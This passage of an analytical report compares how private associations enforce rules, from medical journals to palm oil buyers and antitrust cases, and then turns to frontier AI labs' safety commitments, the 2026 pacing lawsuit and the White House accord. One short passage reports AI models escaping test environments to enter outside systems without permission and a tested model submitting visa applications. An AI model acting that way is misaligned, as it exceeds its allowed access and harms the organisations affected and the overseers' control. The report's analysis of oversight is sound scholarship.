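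Journal editors had leverage over researchers because academics need publications for their careers and drug companies need them to persuade doctors. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group that included the editors of *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would publish a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if it had been registered before the first patient enrolled. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

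Deborah Zarin, Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide measured the effect in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005). The number of registered trials rose by 73 per cent in about five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. Much of this was a rush to enter older trials before the deadline, but by April 2007 the database held more than 40,000 trials and was still gaining over 200 a week.

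Later studies found that many researchers registered their trials late or not at all. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) examined 323 trials published in leading journals in 2008. Only 46 per cent had registered a clearly stated main outcome before the trial ended, and 28 per cent had not been registered at all. Of the properly registered trials, 31 per cent reported a different main outcome from the one they had registered. In 2017, Zarin and other colleagues found that sponsors had registered about a third of recent trials more than three months after the trials began.

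Editors have even less power over missing results, because they can refuse only what someone submits. A sponsor that dislikes its findings may never write them up. Since 2007 US law has required sponsors of many trials to post their results within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre examined 4,209 such trials in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of the trials, and on time or late for 64 per cent. The government could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had not yet fined any.

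### Palm oil buyers and the IOI Group

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), founded in 2004, brings together growers, traders, food companies, banks and campaign groups. It certifies palm oil from plantations that meet its standard, which limits forest clearing. IOI, a large Malaysian producer, was a founding member.

In April 2015 the research group Aidenvironment complained that IOI's Indonesian subsidiaries had cleared rainforest and planted on peat without the required permits. The RSPO's complaints panel suspended IOI's certification from 1 April 2016. The suspension stopped IOI from selling its palm oil as certified, but the RSPO did not ask anyone to stop buying from the company.

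Unilever, Mars and Kellogg were among more than 20 companies that went further than the RSPO and cut or suspended purchases from IOI. They had promised their own customers that their palm oil would not come from cleared forests, and campaigners were watching to see whether they kept that promise. IOI's shares fell by roughly a tenth in the following weeks, though the suspension may not explain all of the fall, because palm oil prices also affect producers' shares.

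IOI sued the RSPO in Switzerland in May and dropped the case in June. After IOI submitted a plan to repair the damage, the RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August, a little over four months after imposing it. Campaigners thought this was too soon. Greenpeace blockaded IOI's refinery in Rotterdam that September and suspended its campaign only in April 2017, when IOI made stronger commitments.

The threat works less well on a producer that does not need these buyers. IndoAgri, part of the Indonesian group that makes Indomie noodles, sold much of its palm oil at home, often as its own brand of cooking oil. The RSPO acted against one of IndoAgri's subsidiaries over labour abuses, and IndoAgri left in early 2019.

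Certification seems to have slowed deforestation by some growers. *Effect of Oil Palm Sustainability Certification on Deforestation and Fire in Indonesia* (2018), by Kimberly Carlson and colleagues, compared certified Indonesian plantations with similar uncertified ones. It estimated that certification cut the rate of deforestation by a third, from 9.8 to 6.6 per cent a year. But growers had mostly certified plantations with little forest left. By 2015 certified plantations held less than 1 per cent of the forest remaining on Indonesia's palm oil plantations.

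### Hollywood's Production Code

The major US film studios adopted the Production Code, a set of moral rules for films, in 1930. They often ignored it until 1934, when a Catholic campaign threatened to keep audiences away. Their trade association then set up an office under Joseph Breen to approve scripts and finished films, and the studios agreed that their own cinemas would not show a film without the office's seal.

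This gave the Breen office power because the studios owned the cinemas that mattered most. In 1945 the five largest studios had an interest in only about 17 per cent of US cinemas, but in cities of more than 100,000 people they were affiliated with at least 70 per cent of the cinemas that showed new films first. A film without a seal could still play in small independent cinemas but was unlikely to earn back the cost of a big production.

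In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case, which led them to sell their cinemas over the following years. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without the Code's seal, and it made money. The Code weakened partly because the studios had lost their cinemas, but also because television was drawing audiences away and a 1952 court ruling had extended free-speech protection to films. The industry replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

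### Advertising and the state backstop

A private body can also pass its hardest cases to a state backstop, a public regulator or court that acts when the body's own enforcement fails. INPO's backstop is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For US advertisers, it is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court for deceptive advertising.

The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division in 1971. Most of its cases begin when a company challenges a competitor's claim, for example that one detergent cleans better than another. The division's lawyers review the evidence and publish a decision, which the advertiser can appeal to a panel. The division can't fine anyone or take an advertisement off the air. If a company refuses to take part or to follow the decision, the division refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission.

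The division reports that about 95 per cent of companies comply. Changing an advertisement is usually cheaper than an FTC investigation, which could also extend to the company's other claims. But the figure covers only the cases the division decides, perhaps a hundred a year, so it leaves out misleading advertisements that nobody challenges.

The division also depends on how much companies fear the FTC, which can decline a case. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use one of its main legal powers to recover money for consumers, so companies now risk less by ignoring a referral.

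### When a gatekeeper's refusal is enough

The strongest gatekeepers here are few in number, can easily see a breach and lose little by refusing.

| Gatekeeper | How it learns of a breach | What refusing costs it | Where an offender can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser makers | Anyone can inspect a public certificate | Some users see warnings | Almost nowhere |
| Medical journals | Editors can check the registry | One paper, when they have many to choose from | Thousands of other journals |
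| Palm oil buyers | Complaints, satellite images and the RSPO's rulings | Finding another supplier | Buyers who don't ask for certification |
| Studio-owned cinemas | The film has no seal | One film, when the studios make plenty of others | Smaller independent cinemas |

How many gatekeepers have to refuse an offender for the penalty to work depends on what the offender needs from them. Suppose there are four, and each independently refuses half the time. A bank wants a certificate that works in every major browser, so one refusal is enough to make the issuer's certificates unsuitable, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. A palm oil producer that sells equally to four buyers loses half its sales on average. A researcher needs only one journal to accept a paper, and the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or 6 per cent. With 20 journals, the chance that all refuse is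 about one in a million.

The editors' committee improved these odds because its members announced the same rule together, and researchers value a paper in a minor journal much less than one in *The Lancet*. Browser makers do not need to act together. Mozilla chose a later cut-off for Entrust than Google did, and either decision alone would have made the company's new certificates unattractive to most large customers.

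### How gatekeepers fail

Gatekeepers' own interests may conflict with the rule. Medical journals earn money by selling reprints of articles, often to the company whose drug the article favours. Andreas Lundh and colleagues found in *Conflicts of Interest at Medical Journals* (2010) that reprints brought in 41 per cent of *The Lancet*'s income in 2005–06, against 3 per cent at the *BMJ*. An editor at a journal that relies on reprints has a reason to be lenient with a large trial that a company registered late.

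Google has a conflict too, because it makes Chrome and issues certificates. The forum's bylaws require a member that qualifies as both an authority and a browser maker to vote as only one, but they don't govern Google's own list. There is little sign that rivalry drove the Entrust decision, since the evidence was public and Mozilla reached the same conclusion. Without public evidence, outsiders would find it much harder to tell.

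An offender can also be so large that refusing it hurts the gatekeeper's own customers. In early 2015 the security company Symantec accounted for more than 30 per cent of valid website certificates. When Google lost confidence in Symantec, it could not make Chrome reject those certificates at once without blocking users from a large part of the web. Google announced a plan to phase them out in March 2017 and finished in October 2018, about 19 months later. Symantec sold the business before then. Entrust, a much smaller issuer, had less than five months between Google's announcement and the cut-off.

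## Antitrust law, fair procedure and the freedom to leave

An association's members often compete with one another, and so do the gatekeepers that act on its rules. The browser makers Google and Mozilla decided separately to drop Entrust. If they had agreed to do so together, Entrust might have sued them under antitrust (competition) law, which limits what rivals may jointly do to another business. Courts can also overturn an expulsion if the association treated the member unfairly. A member that dislikes a penalty, or the politics of membership, can usually leave.

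### When rivals agree to punish a rival

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. A company acting alone can generally refuse to deal with anyone, unless it is close to a monopoly. But when members of an association agree not to do business with an offender, their boycott can be illegal even if the offender broke a sensible rule. The cotton merchants run this risk by listing firms that have not paid arbitration awards.

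*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes two approaches that judges take. Under the rule of reason, they weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Businesses and customers who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their loss.

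Four Supreme Court cases show how this applies to private enforcement. In the 1930s, US dress designers were losing sales to manufacturers that copied their designs and sold the copies for less. Such copying was generally legal. The designers' association, the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, had its members refuse to sell to shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals to settle disputed cases and fined members that supplied a blacklisted shop. Its members sold more than 60 per cent of the women's garments that wholesaled at $10.75 or more.

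The guild enforced its rules effectively, with inspectors, hearings, fines and a damaging boycott, but the Supreme Court held the scheme illegal in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Justice Hugo Black's opinion objected that the guild had set itself up as a kind of private government with its own courts. The guild could not defend the boycott by proving that copying harmed designers, or even that copying was unlawful.

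Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered those firms to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court said this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Because federal securities law required the exchange to supervise its members, it could justify some actions that another trade group could not, but only if they served that purpose. The exchange could not show that cutting Silver's lines did so, because it had given him no notice, explanation or hearing.

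The case that matters most for AI concerns safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics code that forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, calling it a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the Sherman Act. An association can defend a rule by arguing that it makes competition work better, for example by stopping deceptive bids, but not by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous for its industry.

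*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave associations more freedom to expel members. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled Pacific Stationery without notice or a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, worth roughly $10,000 a year. The Court held that such an expulsion, even without a hearing, is not automatically illegal, because a cooperative needs reasonable rules and a way to enforce them.

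The cases suggest that before an association punishes a member or an outsider, it should ask whether it has market power and whether it controls something the target needs in order to compete, as the stock exchange did. It should also ask whether the rule helps competition, for instance by letting customers trust a product they cannot check, and whether the target got notice, reasons and a chance to reply. Fair procedure has counted for less in antitrust law since 1985. It does not make an illegal boycott legal, but it helps an association prove that it acted for the reason it gave.

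Under this test, a court is most likely to stop the associations whose threat of expulsion deters most. Expulsion works best when *s*, the share of membership's benefits still available outside, is close to zero. An association can bring *s* that low only if it controls something members cannot get elsewhere, and courts are most likely to intervene against that kind of control. Pacific lost little by being expelled and the cooperative's rules survived, whereas the guild, which could cut a shop off from most expensive dresses, lost its case.

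Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by acting separately, as the browser makers did, or a statute can protect them. FINRA's penalties have legal protection because Congress provided for bodies like it and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. The AI companies' planned standards body would lack that protection if it worked without government oversight.

Lower courts have allowed safety arguments to a limited extent. The American Medical Association long treated it as unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors, whom it considered unscientific. When chiropractors sued, a federal appeals court let the association argue that it was protecting patients. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), the same court upheld a ruling against the association, partly because the association had not shown that a milder measure, such as a public education campaign, would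 have failed.

### When courts review an expulsion

An expelled member can also sue over the way the association treated it, whether or not competition suffered. The US Constitution's guarantee of due process rarely helps, because it binds governments, not private bodies. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the guarantee did not bind the NCAA, which governs US college sport, even though the NCAA had pressed a public university to suspend its basketball coach, Jerry Tarkanian.

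Most claims rest instead on the association's own rules, which judges tend to treat as a contract with its members. They ask whether the association followed those rules and acted in good faith, but seldom whether its decision was right. They look more closely when the member's livelihood is at stake. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), England's Court of Appeal ruled for a fairground operator who had lost his membership after refusing to pay a £100 fine for "unfair competition" over a site at a Bradford fair. The judges found that nothing he had done could amount to unfair competition under the guild's rules.

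California has gone further. In 1992 the insurer Metropolitan Life removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its lists of approved doctors. His contract let the company do this without giving a reason. Potvin said that other insurers and doctors then stopped dealing with him. In 2000 the state's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that a company with enough power over doctors' ability to practise in an area must treat them fairly before removing them, whatever the contract says. The company must give notice of its reasons and a reasonable chance to answer them, but it need not hold a courtroom trial. FP Canada's hearings, with lawyers, evidence and an appeal, offer much more than that.

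Courts are far more reluctant to judge church discipline. The First Amendment protects religious freedom, and a judge who decided whether a church had expelled someone correctly would often have to interpret its doctrine. The principle goes back to *Watson v. Jones* (1872), in which factions of a Presbyterian church in Louisville had split over slavery and the Supreme Court deferred to the denomination's highest governing body. In 1976 the Court extended the principle to procedure. The Illinois Supreme Court had set aside the Serbian Orthodox Church's removal of its American bishop, Dionisije Milivojevich, because the church had not followed its own rules, and the US Supreme Court reversed that decision. A church that ignores its own rules will therefore usually win in court, where a trade association may well lose. A Southern Baptist church that objected to having only three minutes for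 its appeal would have little chance of winning.

Disputes over church property are different. In *Jones v. Wolf* (1979) the Court let judges settle them by reading deeds and similar documents, as long as they avoid questions of doctrine. That is why a civil court can enforce the United Methodists' trust clause.

A church's legal protection also weakens once a member has left. In 1981 the elders of a Church of Christ in Collinsville, Oklahoma, told Marian Guinn to end a sexual relationship or face public censure. She wrote to withdraw her membership, but they denounced her to the congregation and told other churches nearby. She sued, and a jury awarded her $390,000. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held in 1989 that the elders had been free to discipline her while she belonged but not after she withdrew, because she had consented to the church's authority by joining and could take that consent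 back. It sent the case back so the damages could be reconsidered.

### How the Net-Zero Banking Alliance emptied out

Companies have the same freedom to leave, and large ones can wreck an association by doing so. The United Nations Environment Programme convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. Its members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, set interim targets for 2030 and report their progress every year. At its peak it had more than 140 members, including the six largest US banks.

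Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed, and JPMorgan Chase was the last of the six to leave, on 7 January 2025. Canada's largest banks left within weeks. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the terms, so that banks no longer had to align their lending with a limit of 1.5°C on global warming and could aim for "well below" 2°C. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. On 3 October 2025 the alliance announced that it was closing, though it kept its guidance available for banks to use.

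Political pressure fits the timing best. Nineteen Republican state attorneys general began investigating the six US banks over the alliance in October 2022, but all six stayed for another two years. They then left within nine weeks of Donald Trump's election. A 2021 Texas law also put the banks' business with the state at risk, because it barred state agencies from many contracts with firms that boycott energy companies.

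That pressure is hard to separate from the antitrust threat, since the same officials were behind both. On 27 November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three large asset managers, alleging that they had conspired to cut coal production. Goldman left the banking alliance nine days later. No court ever ruled that the banks had broken the law. The insurers' version of the alliance provides better evidence that legal risk mattered by itself. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, cited antitrust risk when it left in March 2023, long before the change of president, and most of the other large members soon followed.

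The commitment was also weak. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez studied loan records from 19 European countries. They found that banks that made climate commitments did not cut lending to polluting sectors more than banks that made none, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. Banks with the most exposure to polluting industries were more likely to sign up, much as dirtier firms had been more likely to join Responsible Care. GLS, a German ethical bank, had already left in 2023 because other members kept financing fossil fuels.

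All three causes probably played a part, but the weak commitment explains why the other two were enough. A bank could set and publish the same targets outside the alliance, so *s* was close to 1 and it lost almost nothing by leaving. Suppose membership brought a bank $10 million a year in goodwill, and it could keep 90 per cent of that outside. Leaving would lose it $1 million a year, so any political or legal cost of membership above that would be reason enough to leave. The April vote did not help because the banks were leaving over the political and legal cost of membership, and the vote only made the rules easier to keep.

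### The lawsuit over slowing AI

In September 2026, frontier AI developers faced the same two threats, an antitrust claim and political hostility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. One of the three steps he proposed was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support.

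Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public on the day the essay appeared, 12 September. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four providers in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) reports their central claim that the companies agreed progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" and so made subscriptions worth less.

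The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. As of early December 2026 the press had reported no ruling, so the allegations remain untested.

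If there was an agreement, the plaintiffs have a strong argument. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like a limit on output, and the engineers' case suggests that safety is no defence. But the plaintiffs first have to show that the companies agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court threw out a complaint because it showed only that telephone companies had behaved alike, which each might have done for its own reasons. Praising a rival's essay on social media falls short of committing to delay a particular model. The subscribers would also have to show that they got less for their money, which is difficult if the companies kept releasing better models.

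Altman's reply to Amodei could help either side. He wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation to begin the work". The plaintiffs can read that as a plan to coordinate without permission, while OpenAI can answer that Altman meant safety work that any company may do alone.

### Should AI companies get an antitrust waiver?

Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A bill introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, with two members of the House, would go further. According to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), a Just Security article by people who helped develop the proposal, companies could share information about six kinds of serious risk, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. They could also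 jointly delay developing or releasing a model to reduce those risks.

A company relying on this protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop conduct that made the risks worse. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

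Supporters can point to testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said that because of antitrust concerns, members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Companies have other reasons to keep secrets from rivals, and Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also get in the way. But the legal worry is real. If ten million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a jury found that an agreed slowdown had made the service worth 5 per cent less, their loss would be $120 million a year. Tripled damages would be $360 million, and any one defendant could owe all of it.

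The case for new law is stronger for joint delays than for conversations. Felstead describes a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and the others stop work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but the labs have little reason to trust one another. If the labs sign an agreement, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. If each signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back another lab's product. The verification and penalties that make a promise believable also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

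Guidance from the antitrust agencies would not solve this, because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. *Buist* is a private suit, so agency guidance would not have prevented it. When companies feared that sharing information about cyberattacks would break antitrust law, the agencies reassured them in 2014, but Congress still had to pass a law the following year.

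Opponents answer that rivals often have selfish reasons to slow down together. Each would spend less on the race, and rules written by the leaders could keep newcomers out. Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, giving a personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. By October the administration was calling the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

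The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Several suggested using the existing procedure in which companies describe a plan and the Justice Department says whether it would challenge it. One cited the engineers' case and doubted that the agencies could lawfully trade off competition against safety. Another thought the government should regulate AI developers directly because the companies had shown they would not put safety first. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the talk of waivers suggests.

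The panel's middle position is convincing for sharing information about threats, where the harm to competition is small and companies mostly need reassurance. It is less convincing for a joint delay, which guidance cannot protect from private suits. But the Schiff–Banks bill has a weakness there too, because it requires companies to notify the Justice Department but not to get its approval, so they would still decide when to slow down and for how long.

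A law requiring every developer to stop at a given level of danger would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Felstead called this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. In November Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined possible legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

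## What frontier AI companies have promised and whether they kept it

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed the kind of law Amodei outlined, so limits on frontier AI developers in the United States still came largely from their own promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024.

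The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangers, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also agreed to reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they agreed to research social harms and to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

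These promises did not cover models already in use. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Nobody had the job of checking whether they did, and there was no penalty for a breach. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments stayed in place.

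### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. The signatories included the largest US developers as well as xAI, France's Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, made similar promises through a Chinese industry alliance.

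Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in Paris. The framework had to state when the risks from a model would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not do so.

On paper this went much further than the 2023 commitments, because it could require a company to give up a product. But each company chose its own threshold and judged whether its own models had crossed it. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said it was too early to consider a law to enforce AI safety, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The governments' main way to press companies was the next summit, where a company without a framework would be embarrassed.

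METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by late 2025. Some of the other eight build no models near the frontier, so the count overstates how much frontier work was left without a framework.

### Frameworks that a company can rewrite alone

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in much the same way. The company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the model reaches a set level, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing it and tighten security to prevent theft of the weights.

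The frameworks have affected some releases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. Both companies took these precautions without proof that the models were dangerous, and accepted filters that sometimes block harmless questions.

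The companies do all the checking themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership, which makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. These arrangements can restrain a hasty executive, but each company still writes the rules, can amend them, runs the tests and judges the results.

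OpenAI amended its framework in April 2025. It stopped formally tracking mass persuasion as a danger and said it would address it through its rules for users. It also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI said, it would confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than that developer's.

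OpenAI reasoned that one company's restraint does little good if the same danger is already available elsewhere. But the clause ties OpenAI's standard partly to its least careful competitor. If each of two rivals independently has a 20 per cent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. With five rivals it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. OpenAI is therefore more likely to have grounds to relax its standard as the number of developers grows, and it decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

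In May 2025, Anthropic made one of two policy changes that critics noticed. Shortly before applying its stricter security standard for the first time, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic presented this as a clarification of scope. The timing made it look as though the company had fitted the standard to the security it already had, though a standard that nobody can meet is also of little use.

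The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the original policy's unilateral commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that stopping alone while competitors continued would not have helped anyone.

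Kaplan makes a serious argument that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place at the front. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise, and the main change by 2026 was how much it stood to lose by pausing. If a company can withdraw a promise once keeping it becomes expensive, the promise won't restrain the company when restraint would be expensive. Amodei's proposal seven months later for companies to slow down together follows from the same reasoning, and it led to the antitrust suit.

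### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders announced that members had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to those models' safety, and contribute to the Forum's joint work. The members fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board.

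In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and AI abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement gives the companies a private channel for warnings, which they lacked when they promised in 2023 to share information. In describing the agreement, the Forum mentions no penalty for a member that does not report a danger.

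The criteria also include no way to suspend or expel a member that stops meeting them. A written procedure might change little, since the chemical industry's association had a policy of revoking membership and never used it. The Forum would also find it hard to expel a member because it has only six. If they paid equal dues, expelling one would cut the Forum's income by a sixth. The other five would also stop learning about the dangers that company found, and its warnings may be the ones they most need.

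### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the president now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its two pages, under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

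1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend, during both training and use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
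3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Recent incidents had prompted the passage about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases.

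The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law, but it creates no new legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices broken promises to consumers. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

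Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments and belong to the Forum. No developer from outside the United States, such as Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba, signed it either. Nvidia and xAI signed but are not on the Forum's list of members. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both groups, so neither group represents the whole US industry.

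The 2023 commitments already had outsiders test the models. The accord adds an internal team and an outside auditor to check whether the company's controls work. On the day of the signing, according to Duball, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Under the accord's second and fourth layers, an internal team could take such a concern to independent directors.

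But the findings go no further than the directors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reads each plant's grade aloud to rival chief executives, lets the insurer see it, and notifies the regulator of serious problems. None of the accord's four layers does anything similar. The company also hires the outside auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells such assessments, sees a loophole in who audits the auditors.

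### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates. The administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chairman who had been suspicious of antitrust exemptions for AI companies. The task force took its first "action" after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

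On December 3, members of the task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it owns. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
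| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Some of these duties are easy to check, such as having an auditor by New Year's Day. The rest are looser. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, so one that misses the date has arguably not broken its commitment. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on December 31 could still be working when the next several models come out.

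### Scoring the 2023 commitments

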